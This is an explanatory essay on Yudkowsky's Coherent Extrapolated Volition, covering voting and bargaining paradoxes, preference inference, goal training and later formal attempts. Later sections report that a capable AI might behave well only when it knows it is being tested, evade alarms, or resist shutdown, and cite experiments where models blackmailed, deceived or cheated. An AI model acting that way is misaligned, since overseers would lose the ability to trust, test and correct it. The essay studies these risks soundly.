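Majority voting fails because it can produce loops. Suppose one person ranks A over B over C, another ranks B over C over A, and a third ranks C over A over B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is the same kind of loop as the circular pizza preferences that Yudkowsky discussed, although each person here is consistent.

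A points system avoids the loop but creates another problem. Suppose each person gives two points to their favourite option, one to the next and none to the last. If three people rank A above B above C, and two rank B above C above A, then B beats A by 7 points to 6. Now suppose the two people decide that C is worse than A, and change their ranking to B, A, C. A then wins by 8 points to 7, although nobody has changed their mind about whether A is better than B. An AI using this system might choose a different future because some people changed their minds about a third option that nobody ranks first.

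CEV doesn't have to meet all of Arrow's requirements. The easiest to give up is a complete ranking, since Yudkowsky already allows the AI to have no answer where wishes conflict. But requiring a large majority doesn't rule out loops in the group's preferences. If ten people rank ten options, each starting one place further along the list than the last and wrapping round at the end, then nine of the ten prefer the first option to the second, nine prefer the second to the third, and so on until nine prefer the tenth to the first. Requiring everyone to agree would prevent this, but then one person could block any change.

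The AI would also not need a rule that works for every combination of rankings if people's extrapolated wishes followed a helpful pattern. For example, suppose the options can be arranged on a line so that each person likes them less the further they are from their favourite in either direction. Majority voting among an odd number of voters then produces no loops, and the middle person's favourite wins. The results of List and his colleagues are slightly encouraging here. However, the line would have to include every possible future for humanity, and these are much harder to arrange this way than levels of spending.

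Yudkowsky's own proposal drops a different assumption, that the rule uses only the order in which people rank the options. In CEV, a strong preference counts for more than a weak one. This could avoid Arrow's impossibility result, but not by itself. The economist Amartya Sen showed that the impossibility remains if the rule takes into account how strongly each person prefers one option to another but cannot compare that strength between people.

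### Comparing how much people care

A utility function describes a person's choices, but its scale is arbitrary. If you multiply every number in it by ten, it still describes the same choices, including choices between gambles. But an AI that added up people's utilities would then give that person ten times as much influence.

In 1955, John Harsanyi assumed that each person maximises expected utility, that the group does too, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. He proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The theorem doesn't specify the weights, and it is hard to combine people's extrapolated wishes without choosing them.

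One way to choose them is to put everyone on a common scale. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, discuss this for conflicting moral theories rather than people. One method gives every theory's best option the same score, and every theory's worst option the same score. Another adjusts the scales so that each theory's scores have the same variance, a measure of how spread out they are. They report that earlier work, partly by Ord, found variance the most promising method, though such methods can break other principles of rational choice.

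The two methods can give different answers when applied to people. Suppose Ines and Omar must decide how to use a piece of land. Ines badly wants a park and cares very little about anything else, while Omar would be equally happy with a school or a clinic.

| Option | Ines | Omar | Total with equal best and worst | Total with equal variance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Park | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.38 |
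| School | 0.1 | 1 | 1.10 | 2.24 |
| Clinic | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Car park | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The last column divides each person's scores by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance, which is about 0.42 for Ines and 0.5 for Omar. The school wins by one method and the park by the other. Equal variance helps Ines because she cares about only one option, while Omar likes two. Adding options that neither wants would change the spread of their scores and could change the result again.

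An AI that understood brains might look for a more direct measure, such as the intensity of people's emotions. But a calm person who would die for a cause may show less emotion than someone watching their football team lose. The AI would also have to predict how strongly people would feel after decades of reflection they haven't done. Designers might still agree on rough comparisons in easy cases, such as that being tortured matters more than getting the wrong juice. Weighing one group's deepest convictions against another's would be harder.

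### A parliament of delegates

A bargain can avoid some of these comparisons, because each side only has to decide whether a deal is better for it than no deal. In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) proposed something like this for a single person who isn't sure which moral theory is correct. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be correct. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. If 90% of the delegates represent egoism and 10% represent utilitarianism, the person might live selfishly but give some money to reduce the risk of human extinction.

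Under ordinary voting, the egoists would have no reason to offer the utilitarians anything. Bostrom therefore has the delegates act as if the decision were a lottery, in which an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning. In fact the option with the most votes always wins, but the delegates don't know that. A minority can then get its way on the issues it cares about most by giving up its influence over others.

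Yudkowsky later borrowed the model for CEV, with delegates who represent people instead of theories. He thought it would let a small group of animal-rights activists protect animals, because most people, with a superintelligence to provide for them, would gain little from hurting animals.

Suppose activists make up 10% of the population. They value protecting animals at 20 and getting their way on everything else at 1. The other 90% value being free to hurt animals at 0.2 and getting their way on everything else at 5.

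| Group | Expected value of a lottery on both issues | Activists decide about animals, majority decides the rest |
|---|---:|---:|
| Activists | 2.1 | 20 |
| Majority | 4.68 | 5 |

Both sides prefer the deal to the lottery. Multiplying all the activists' numbers by a thousand would make no difference, because nobody compares them with the majority's. But both sides may also prefer other deals to the lottery, and the delegates would need a way to choose among them. Bostrom called his parliament "a kind of metaphor" and said it was "a bit under-determined". Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, say the approach is so underspecified that it is largely unclear what such a parliament would do, and they use the mathematical theory of bargaining to make it more precise.

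In that theory, the outcome if negotiations fail matters because it determines what each side can threaten. In Bostrom's version, that outcome is a lottery in which every voter has an equal chance of becoming dictator.

### What happens when some people want others to suffer

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Thomas Cederborg (2023) imagines a tiny number of fanatics who want everyone else punished as heretics. They sincerely believe that heretics deserve it, and aren't bluffing to get a better deal. To focus on the bargaining, Cederborg assumes that the AI has extrapolated everyone's wishes perfectly.

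If there is no deal, the fanatics' delegates will vote for the worst punishment that a superintelligence can devise. Every delegate must act as if a lottery gave those votes some chance of winning. The heretics' delegates therefore offer to vote for a lesser punishment, and the fanatics' delegates accept because they prefer a near certainty of that to a small chance of the worst. The lesser punishment then gets the most votes, and the AI carries it out without holding a lottery.

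Yudkowsky later added a note to his page on CEV that explains the problem with numbers. Suppose 1% of people would use their power to create an outcome worth −100 to everyone else, while the other 99% would create one worth +1. For an ordinary person, the lottery is worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01.

That is slightly worse than getting nothing, so the ordinary person's delegate would let the 1% use all the universe's resources as they liked, provided they agreed not to hurt anybody. If the fanatics are only 0.5%, the lottery is worth 0.995 − 0.5 = +0.495. Ordinary people would refuse a deal worth less than that, but they could still lose about half of what they would have without the fanatics.

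The result depends on how much harm the fanatics would do as well as on how many there are. If x is their share of the population and h is the harm they would do, the lottery is worth (1 − x) − xh to an ordinary person.

| Share who are fanatics | Value of the threatened outcome | Value of the lottery to others |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5% | −100 | +0.495 |
| 1% | −100 | −0.01 |
| 1% | −1,000 | −9.01 |
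| 0.0001% | −1,000,000,000 | about −999 |

In the last row, about 8,000 of the eight billion people would be fanatics, and everyone else's delegates would accept an outcome worth −900, nine times as bad as the one threatened in the first row. On a scale from 0 for the worst possibility to 1 for the best, that outcome scores about 0.999999, so the parliament would treat people as nearly indifferent between this punishment and the future they most want. The same thing would happen with the "equal best and worst" method for comparing Ines and Omar if the options included something unimaginably bad.

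A commenter on Cederborg's essay gave a milder example with some cake and five people, one of whom is a sadist who likes spanking. The sadist has a 20% chance of winning the lottery, so the others would be better off with nothing if a spanking is more than four times as bad as cake is good.

Cederborg's argument assumes that some people would still want this after extrapolation. Yudkowsky could reply that hardly anyone would, since most cruelty rests on mistakes or on impulses that people wish they didn't have. But if there is no limit to how much harm a superintelligence could threaten, one person in eight billion might be enough for the argument to hold.

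In 2023 Yudkowsky agreed that the objection was more than enough reason not to start negotiations from a random dictator. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, was "not reliably smart enough to implement CEV", and that ordinary humans probably shouldn't try to implement it anyway.

It isn't obvious what the builders should use instead. Dropping the pretend lottery would remove both the fanatics' threat and the activists' protection, and a bare majority could then do whatever it liked. Newberry and Ord prefer a real lottery in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. That would be worse here, because the AI might carry out the threat. The builders could require everyone's agreement for any change, so that nobody has to accept a deal that makes them worse off. But someone who wants others to suffer would then have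 a reason to veto anything that helped those people.

Cederborg suggests that the AI should ignore any preference about a person, say Steve, unless the preference expresses concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of including it. The fanatics could then no longer threaten the heretics. Cederborg also argues that any AI that does what a group wants is dangerous to the group's members, because billions of other people will decide which preferences about Steve the AI adopts.

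Cederborg's rule would stop the kind of blackmail he describes, but it would require the builders to decide what a preference is about. Suppose Steve wants to create artificial people and torture them. Other people's wish to stop him is about both Steve, who wouldn't approve of including it, and his victims. If the AI ignored the wish, the rule would protect the torturer. Yudkowsky refused to write a bill of rights into the starting procedure because he expected to make mistakes like this. Cederborg's example shows why leaving one out might be harmful, since the fanatics would make their threat during the first negotiation, before extrapolated humanity could add any rights.

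Yudkowsky's fallback in case the majority was selfish might prevent such an outcome, because the project's contributors could reject it. But they would be protecting people from a bargaining rule that the builders had chosen, and choosing a better rule would be safer.

### Votes for copies

An AI that predicts people's wishes doesn't rely on ballots, so nobody can influence it by lying about what they want. But people could still try to influence whom it counts. Wei Dai imagined a villain called Dr. Evil who learns that a CEV project will finish in a week. He can't build a rival superintelligence in time, but he can scan his own brain and run the scan on a computer.

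Dr. Evil makes a trillion copies of himself. He doesn't have enough storage for them all, but identical copies compress into a file only slightly larger than a single copy. In case the AI counts identical copies as one person, he gives each a unique experience, which still leaves them similar enough to compress well. If the AI gives every person an equal vote, the eight billion other people now have less than 1% of the vote.

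A fanatic would need far fewer copies to exploit the random-dictator lottery. If the threatened outcome were worth −100, about 80 million copies would reduce the lottery's value to zero for everyone else, even if only one person had originally wanted anyone to suffer.

The AI might extrapolate Dr. Evil into a better man, or his copies might fight over who gets to rule, but neither is certain. The first depends on his character, and he could avoid the second by wanting the world arranged in a certain way instead of wanting to rule it himself. The AI also couldn't rely on its makers' intention to exclude him unless they had found a way to put that intention into the procedure.

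The AI could give less weight to people who are very similar to each other. This would reduce all the copies of one person to little more than one vote, but would also penalise ordinary people who share their neighbours' views. Someone with bizarre opinions would gain influence because nobody else held them. Weighting people by how much thinking they do would give less influence to copies compressed in storage, but would help anyone rich enough to run copies at full speed.

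The AI could instead include everyone who could have existed, so that making more people has no effect. It would then need a definition of a possible human. If it counted every mind similar enough to some typical one, whoever chose the typical mind would control the result. If it used the average of existing minds as the typical one, Dr. Evil could shift the average with his copies.

A cut-off date seems more practical. The AI could count only people who were alive on a certain day, before anyone could copy a mind. Dai's example makes this look somewhat arbitrary, because groups with high birth rates have been growing for centuries, and it is hard to say why their growth should count when Dr. Evil's doesn't. Counting the population of 1900 instead of 2000 would change every group's share. A date would also exclude children born after it, unless other people's wishes protected them. But an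 arbitrary date can still prevent cheating if the builders announce it only after it has passed.

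## Why do its proponents call it unfinished, and what would a working design need?

It is easy to say in English that an AI should count only people who were alive on a certain date, but someone would still have to turn that into instructions a machine can follow. The same is true of the rest of CEV, and Yudkowsky never claimed otherwise. In his 2004 essay, he described what he wanted but not how to get it, left the central procedure as "something complicated", and allowed that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005. He also warned that the technical challenge might be too hard, and that the problems he was still working on "may be impossible or ill-defined". He intended to trust a design only to the extent that he had seen it work.

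### What a theory would add

Yudkowsky's wording doesn't settle how to program the clause "if we knew more". One team might give its model of Fred every fact in an encyclopaedia, while another answers only the questions its model predicts Fred would ask. The two models could then predict that Fred would want different things, and the wording gives no grounds for saying that either team got it wrong. By contrast, two programs that alphabetize a list of names may work quite differently but should produce the same list, and if they don't, anyone can find out which one has a mistake.

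Yudkowsky objects to telling an AI to work out what is "right", because the programmers have to give it "an actual computable question" instead of a word. "If we knew more" improves on "right", since people agree on how it applies to many simple cases, such as Fred and the diamond, but it isn't yet defined precisely enough for two teams to program it the same way.

A theory should also make predictions that could turn out to be false. The 2004 essay includes one. If human moral judgement depended on some property of brains that no computer could reproduce, the AI would be unable to predict people's judgements, and the attempt would fail early and harmlessly. Passing that test would show only that people are predictable. Nobody will meet the Fred who has thought for fifty years, so nobody can compare him with the AI's estimate. A team could test shorter extrapolations, for example by predicting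 how a long report will change a hundred people's opinions and then giving it to them. Good results would justify some confidence in short extrapolations, but the team would still need a reason to trust long ones.

### Telling wishes from mistakes

An AI that extrapolates people's wishes has to begin with what they value now, and much of its evidence will be what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, investigated how much this evidence can reveal. They divide a person into two parts. A reward function R gives a score to each action in each situation, according to how much the person values it. A planner p turns those values into behaviour, and contains all of the person's reasoning, habits and biases. The result is a policy π, which specifies what the person does in each situation, so

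p(R) = π.

The AI observes a person's behaviour, π, and has to work out their reward function, R. Armstrong and Mindermann make this as easy as possible by assuming that the AI already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. It still can't find R, because for any reward function, some planner would turn it into π. To prove this, they choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π.

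Suppose Priya buys a lottery ticket every Friday, when posters advertise a big draw, and never on a Monday. At least five explanations fit this pattern.

| What Priya values | How she chooses | How an AI would help her |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | She follows a fixed habit | It makes no difference what the AI does |
| Buying on Fridays and not on Mondays, for its own sake | She picks whatever she values most | Make sure she gets her Friday ticket |
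| Buying on Mondays and not on Fridays, for its own sake | She picks whatever she values least | Swap the days |
| Having money | She overrates her chances when she sees the posters | Tell her the odds |
| Losing money | She plans as if she wanted to have money, and overrates her chances when she sees the posters | Help her lose as much as possible |

All five explanations predict the same purchases every week, so the AI couldn't rule any of them out even if it watched Priya for the rest of her life. Almost everyone would still choose the explanation that she wants money and misjudges the odds.

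Scientists often handle this kind of problem by choosing the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every explanation of Priya must contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour. Those in the top three rows contain hardly anything else, since each takes the record of what she does and adds a short rule, such as "whatever she does is what she wants". The sensible explanation also has to specify how much a poster distorts her judgement, and human biases are full of such details. In one experiment, people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An AI that prefers simple explanations will therefore tend to choose the silly ones. It also can't use simplicity to work out whether Priya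 wants to have money or lose it, because reversing both her values and her planning adds almost nothing to the length of the program.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the silly explanations are among the simplest if the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They only conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complex, and their arguments for that are mostly qualitative. But an AI that guesses wrongly could do a lot of damage. They cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that if a person's values could be anything at all, then whatever the AI does, there are some values under which the gap between its result and the best possible one is at least half the gap between the worst and the best.

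People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone, such as ideas about what behaviour is sensible. They call these normative assumptions and hope that an AI would need only a few. When Wei Dai raised a similar problem in 2003, Yudkowsky hoped to solve it by examining people's brains. That would provide evidence that the theorem doesn't cover, but the AI would still need a rule for deciding which brain activity represents a value and which a mistake.

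Researchers have not settled on such a rule. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 papers on giving AI human values and finds that most of them don't define values and rely heavily on "preferences" instead. A paper can make progress without defining its terms, but a team building CEV could not simply look up what its AI should extrapolate.

### Defining the extrapolation without going in circles

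Once the AI knows what people value, it needs a precise description of how to improve their judgement. In 2004, Yudkowsky expected this description to consist of mathematical choices, optimisation targets and training games in which teams of agents push billiard balls around, but he did not provide any of these. His later version also does not specify the order in which a person should hear the arguments, and that order could decide what someone like Nora ends up wanting.

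Yudkowsky's method of repeated improvement also doesn't remove a circularity. The AI is supposed to look ahead and protect what people will come to value, but that depends partly on what the AI does, which in turn depends on what it expects them to value.

Suppose an AI is planning a town whose inhabitants will grow fond of whatever it builds. If it predicts that they will love canals and builds canals, they will love canals, and the same is true of gardens. Either prediction would come true, so the AI can't use accuracy to choose between them. In another town, people always want whatever they don't have. If the AI builds canals they will want gardens, and if it builds gardens they will want canals, so no prediction can come true once the AI acts on it. Let f(x) be what people would value if the AI acted on the prediction x. The AI needs an x for which f(x) = x, and there may be several or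 none.

Yudkowsky was "still pondering the order-of-evaluation problem" when he published the essay. A designer could avoid the recursion by having the AI predict what people would value in an imaginary world where it never acts. But people in that world might eventually damage their own minds, so the AI would also need a way to tell when their values were no longer reliable. Yudkowsky's later page still lists recursion as one reason CEV is a "weird goal" and gives no general rule for handling it.

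### Predicting people without creating them

A very detailed simulation of Fred might be conscious. In that case, an AI that simulated him thinking for fifty years would have created a person, made him live through those years and then switched him off. If it did this a thousand times for each of eight billion people, the simulated people would live through 400 trillion years in total. Some of those lives would probably be terrible, since the AI has to consider what people would do in bad circumstances too.

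Yudkowsky answered that people can predict one another, at least roughly, without creating new people in their imaginations. He also thought that no AI could simulate a person perfectly, however much computing power it had, because random quantum events would make the real person's life diverge from the simulated one. The AI would therefore have to rely on approximate predictions anyway. A ban on conscious simulations might limit how well the AI could predict each individual, but the AI might still predict humanity as a whole quite reliably.

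Statistics supports this up to a point. Suppose the AI can tell only that each of 10,000 people has a 60% chance of coming to support some policy. If their decisions are independent, it can be about 95% confident that between 59% and 61% of them will support it. But if the AI has left out something that affects everybody's thinking, it will make the same mistake about all 10,000 people, and adding more people won't help.

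Yudkowsky worried about this kind of systematic bias. He thought a ban on conscious simulations might even prevent the extrapolation from starting, because the AI has to know which simulations are conscious before it runs them. People disagree about that, and on moral questions the AI is supposed to find out what they would think after further reflection. To do so, it would have to model people thinking about consciousness, without knowing which models it was allowed to use. Yudkowsky left the problem open, writing, "Ask me again about this problem in a year."

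His later page on CEV doesn't return to the problem. A cautious team might avoid it by using only models so crude that hardly anyone would think they were conscious. Such models could be good enough to predict that people don't want to become paperclips. They would be less convincing for predicting how someone's moral views would develop over several decades, where the AI would need the most detail.

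### Making a trained system hold the goal

When Yudkowsky wrote the 2004 essay, he expected to teach CEV to an AI whose goal system he understood. Developers now build their most capable systems by training large neural networks. They choose a loss function, which measures how bad the network's outputs are, and a program repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the loss. No programmer writes down the network's goal, and it isn't obvious that the network will have the goal its developers intended.

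Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI ruin*, listed 43 reasons to expect that a very capable general AI would be lethal, several of them about this problem. According to MIRI's *AGI ruin*, a later edition of the list, training a network hard on an exact loss function doesn't make the network pursue that function in new situations. Yudkowsky's evidence is human evolution, which favoured people who passed on more of their genes but produced people who care about many other things and use contraception. He also claims that nobody knows how to use training to aim a network at particular things in the outside world rather than at its inputs and rewards. This would be a serious obstacle for CEV, since no camera or reward signal can measure what people would want after fifty years of reflection.

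The evolutionary evidence is a single case, and developers have advantages that natural selection did not, such as being able to choose the training examples and change them when something goes wrong. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, make a more general argument that doesn't depend on evolution. They divide the gap between a trained model and an ideal one into three parts:

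total gap = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error.

Approximation error arises because no network of limited size can represent every possible rule. Estimation error comes from learning from a limited set of examples. For instance, a network might learn to recognise insects partly by the leaves behind them, then fail when it sees an insect on a different background. Optimisation error arises because training stops before finding the best available parameter values. None of these errors can be negative, and in practice none is zero, so a trained model will almost certainly fall short of its objective.

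The gap could be too small to matter, but Maier and colleagues argue that it might grow disastrously if a powerful system pursues its slightly wrong objective hard enough, and that developers can't know in advance when this will happen. They support this with other people's mathematical results, but they have no experiment showing that it will happen to an advanced AI. For CEV, the estimation error is the most worrying because developers can't show a network even one extrapolated volition that they know to be correct, whereas they can show it millions of correctly labeled pictures.

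### Keeping the goal while the system changes

When Yudkowsky called goal stability relatively straightforward in 2004, he had in mind a well-specified goal and an AI that could prove, before each change to its own code, that the change would preserve that goal. A trained network's goal is spread across billions of numbers that nobody fully understands, so it may not be possible to define the goal precisely enough for such a proof.

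A working CEV design would also need an unusual kind of stability. The AI must keep its procedure through every ordinary improvement to its code but still let extrapolated humanity replace that procedure. MIRI tried to solve a seemingly simpler problem: describing an AI that would let people shut it down without trying to get them to. Yudkowsky reports that the attempt failed.

Yudkowsky also thinks errors in an AI's goals are harder to correct than errors in its beliefs. An AI that believes a bridge is stronger than it is will make wrong predictions, and training can use those errors to correct the belief. An AI with a slightly wrong goal can predict everything accurately and have no reason to change. Many goals are stable in this sense, so an AI that drifted from CEV to something similar might stay there. He expects that a rapid increase in ability could break several safeguards at once,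 before anyone could repair them.

### Checking the result

Yudkowsky's rule in 2004 was that programmers should trust no part of the design until they saw that it worked better than they did. He applied this to combinations of parts too, since parts that work separately may fail together. Before the programmers set the AI running permanently, he wanted them to verify that it was significantly better than they were at checking whether a friendly AI works sensibly.

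It's difficult to see how the programmers could verify the AI's ability to find faults in a design. They might insert 100 faults into various designs and compare how many they find with how many the AI finds. If the programmers found 60 and the AI found 95, they would have a reason to trust it with faults of that kind. But the test would include only faults that someone had thought of, and the programmers are most worried about the ones that nobody has.

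Developers might try to inspect the AI directly, but Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that nobody understood the inner workings of large networks well enough to tell whether one was planning to kill us. Training a network to avoid thoughts that set off an alarm would partly train it to have bad thoughts that the alarm doesn't detect. A sufficiently capable AI could also behave well during tests because it knew they were tests. If its plans used facts nobody else knew, people could not work out all the consequences by reading the plans.

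These difficulties would affect any very capable AI. CEV's builders also couldn't treat a shocking answer as proof of a fault, and they might be tempted to try different definitions until one passed all their tests. Yudkowsky warns against this because he thinks that if a project needed a dozen attempts, the definition that finally passed would probably be the first one whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

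Suppose that 10% of the definitions a team thinks of are sound and always pass, and that a flawed one has a 20% chance of passing. The probability that a definition is sound, given that it has passed, is then

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 36%.

If only 1% of the team's definitions are sound, this falls to about 5%. A long series of failures is evidence that the team rarely thinks of sound definitions, so they should trust the next success less.

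### Why CEV would come second

Yudkowsky later ruled out CEV for a first AI, partly because an open-ended mission is harder to make safe than a limited task. He also thinks even CEV's basic terms, such as "know more", are complicated and depend partly on values.

He therefore suggests that the programmers might first build a system that does what he calls "Do What I Know I Mean", which would follow an instruction in the sense intended by the person giving it, and then tell this system to carry out CEV. But understanding what people mean is also too complicated to program by hand, so they would need a more basic system that can learn goals, and would use it to teach the AI how to interpret instructions. CEV would rely on both layers, at least until the AI first rewrote itself.

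A mistake in the lowest layer could spoil everything above it. Suppose the goal-learning system has learned to give answers that please its trainers. When they tell it to find out what humanity would want, it might look for the answer they would most like to hear. They would probably approve of the result, and could easily mistake their approval for evidence that CEV was working.

A Task AGI would avoid some of these problems, because its operators would not need to define humanity's volition, combine billions of wishes or decide what an improved person would think. Yudkowsky thinks CEV would be a good first target only if it turns out to be formally simpler than it looks and people have an unusually long time to work on safety before general AI arrives.

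Yudkowsky returned to this choice in 2022 in *AGI ruin*. One approach is to build an AI that wants exactly what people would want after extrapolation, so it can safely act without their permission. The other is to build a corrigible AI, which lets people correct it or switch it off even though it doesn't fully share their values. He thinks people sometimes confuse the two and then underestimate how hard both are.

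Yudkowsky considers CEV impossible to achieve on the first attempt. He thinks the training data, the learning method and what the AI would have to learn are all far out of reach. Replacing handwritten rules with teaching would not be enough, because the idea is too strange and complicated to teach reliably the first time. The first attempt matters because he expects a serious mistake with a sufficiently powerful AI to kill everyone. He does think a safe superintelligence is possible in principle. With a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple methods that work, he thinks people could probably build one in six months.

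Yudkowsky thinks a Task AGI would also be hard to build. He says that corrigible AI looks "lethally unworkable" too, though less so than CEV. The machine would have to do something powerful enough to stop other groups from building a dangerous superintelligence. His example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, and chose it as a slight overestimate of how powerful the machine would need to be. A system that could do it would be extremely dangerous if it had the wrong goal. Starting with a Task AGI would avoid the problems specific to CEV, but its builders would still need to know how to give it a goal and verify the result, which Yudkowsky has always called the hardest part.

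### Do language models already understand human values?

Much of this pessimism is about communicating complicated human wishes to a machine, and machines have become very good at understanding what people say. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, claims that this should have made MIRI's researchers more optimistic. His main example was GPT-4, a language model (a neural network that learns to predict text) that OpenAI released that year.

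Yudkowsky once imagined someone asking a genie to get their mother out of a burning building. The genie throws her out of it, because the wish didn't say she should arrive unharmed. A language model wouldn't make this mistake if someone asked it which rescue plan was better. Barnett says MIRI's researchers expected it to be hard to write an explicit function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones as well as an ordinary person does. He thought a function "about as good as humans" was close, because people could soon ask a language model to judge almost any outcome. He doesn't claim that MIRI expected a superintelligence to be unable to understand people, and he said explicitly that he wasn't claiming GPT-4 cares about human values.

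Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict which outcomes people would approve of. He thinks making an AI's predictions accurate is relatively easy and shaping its preferences is much harder. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because all that detail has to get into the AI's preferences.

Other people tried to work out whether the two men disagreed about anything besides history. One commenter suggested that a language model makes the target much smaller, since a programmer could write a short instruction to ask the model what is good. Someone answered that an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever picks up would also be short, and nobody thinks that would solve the problem. Another commenter objected that the person on the phone would be slow and wouldn't know the context, while a language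 model could be part of the AI and use everything the AI knows. That is a good reason to think a language model is more useful than a telephone, but it doesn't explain how to make the AI act on the model's answers, or what would happen if a superintelligence searched for plans that the model wrongly rates as good.

Language models are a large step towards a system that understands what people mean by their instructions, which is one of the layers Yudkowsky thought CEV would need. They may also help with the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. People have written a great deal about each other's wishes and mistakes, and a language model trained on this writing would probably produce the explanation that Priya wants money and overrates her chances. Treating people's writing as a guide to their values is itself a normative assumption, but a reasonable one.

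Language models help less with extrapolation. A model trained on everything the ancient Greeks wrote could have answered questions about Greek values very well, but it would probably have reproduced the mistakes that extrapolation is meant to correct. A modern model may give an intelligent answer when asked what people would want after fifty years of reflection, but its training text contains no examples of the right answer. Barnett partly avoids this objection because he regards CEV as an ideal to hope for, not as the minimum needed to avoid disaster. His argument is therefore better evidence about a Task AGI than about CEV.

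### Understanding a value and acting on it

An AI could describe human values accurately without acting on them, just as a con artist may understand what his victims care about and use that knowledge to rob them. A developer can test the AI's understanding by asking it questions. To find out whether a value governs its behavior, the developer needs to see what it does when another action would earn it a better score, and when it has no reason to think anyone is checking.

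Some of Barnett's readers doubted that the distinction is so clear in a language model. One asked how anybody could know that GPT-4 predicts human preferences without having any of its own. This is a fair challenge, since people who say that a model doesn't care about anything need evidence too. Another reader, VojtaKovarik, was willing to say that current models do care about people's preferences, but he thought the question was whether much more powerful systems would do so robustly. They would have to care about nothing else, apply the values correctly in new situations and keep doing so under much greater pressure to achieve results. He would be more optimistic if developers could make models that nobody could trick into misbehaving, without adding separate filters.

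By early 2026, some researchers had become much less worried. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he saw no point in more speculative work on keeping AI under human control. He thinks that training on human text gives models a fairly natural understanding of human values. He also disputes Yudkowsky's claim that people will have only one chance, arguing that models have improved gradually and developers have been able to learn from their failures. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

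Others thought the hardest part was still to come. Jan Leike, who leads a safety team at the AI company Anthropic, agreed that developers can improve their safeguards step by step, but said they were still working "on easy mode" because their models weren't really superhuman yet. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expected many methods to stop working once models were far more capable than people. In experiments designed to bring out bad behaviour, some models had also blackmailed, deceived or cheated. These results show that a model can understand human values well enough to discuss them and still act against them, though not how often this happens in ordinary use.

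Gradual progress is most useful when developers can recognise failures. They can usually tell when a model has misunderstood an instruction or cheated on a test, and they can train the next one to do better. If an AI running CEV misjudged what humanity would want after decades of reflection, its developers might have no way of noticing, even after correcting many earlier models.

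## Has anyone turned the idea into a specification or an experiment?

Several people have specified or tested the idea, but only parts of it. The most exact definitions require a complete model of a human brain or an unlimited computer, so nobody can run them. The experiments use ordinary people and language models, and none comes close to the fifty years of reflection Yudkowsky had in mind.

### A simulated person who thinks for centuries

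In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano offered what he believed was the first precisely specified goal that was "not terrible". By this low bar, he meant that an AI could pursue the goal without any restrictions and this would not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes his construction. The programmers first make a mathematical model of a single human brain. They then specify an imaginary environment in which that brain spends centuries thinking about what is good. At the end, the simulated person states a utility function U, and the AI's goal is to maximise U.

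This avoids several questions that Yudkowsky's wording left open. The programmers don't have to define "knew more" or "thought faster", because they describe only the starting brain and its resources. The simulated person decides what to study and when to stop. Two teams that used the same brain and the same environment would define the same U, even if neither could compute it.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares this to defining n as the number of primes below 2^(2¹⁰⁰). The definition is exact, but nobody will ever count the primes. A mathematician can still say that roughly one number in 9 × 10²⁹ is prime at that size, because a theorem approximates how common primes are among numbers of a given size. The AI would likewise have to estimate U without running the simulation. But no theorem describes how a brain changes over centuries of thought, so the AI's estimate might be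 badly wrong and nobody could tell.

An exact definition can also be arbitrary. Suppose the programmers model Nora, whose values depend on which of two arguments she hears first. They would be choosing her final values, probably without knowing it, when they arranged the books in her simulated library.

A stranger problem arises if the simulated person thinks about the AI. A careful person would want to know what a superintelligence might do with each version of U before choosing one. But then the AI's expected behaviour would affect the choice, and the AI might find a way to get a U that is easy to maximise. A simulated person who ignored the AI would avoid this problem, but would choose U without considering what the AI would do with it.

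Christiano didn't think he had an adequate solution to the problem of controlling an AI. His definition covers longer thought by one person and leaves everyone else's interests to that person's judgement. The builders would still need a way to make a real system pursue U.

### Finding the values in a brain

Christiano let the simulated person say what they valued, but June Ku, who came to the problem from academic philosophy, wanted the AI to work out a person's values from their brain. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* introduces the result, MetaEthical.AI, a program Ku wrote in a little-known language based on set theory. Its inputs are a complete low-level causal model of the world and similar models of adult human brains. Ku assumes that both are available and that computation is unlimited.

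The program first looks for a decision algorithm that matches the brain. A decision algorithm is a set of beliefs and preferences, with rules for acting on them. It must have the same structure as the brain's causal processes and describe the brain's behaviour concisely. It should also be charitable, representing the person as being as reasonable as possible. The program then assigns meanings to the person's thoughts. It treats basic sensations as referring to their own occurrence and builds other concepts by combining them logically and causally.

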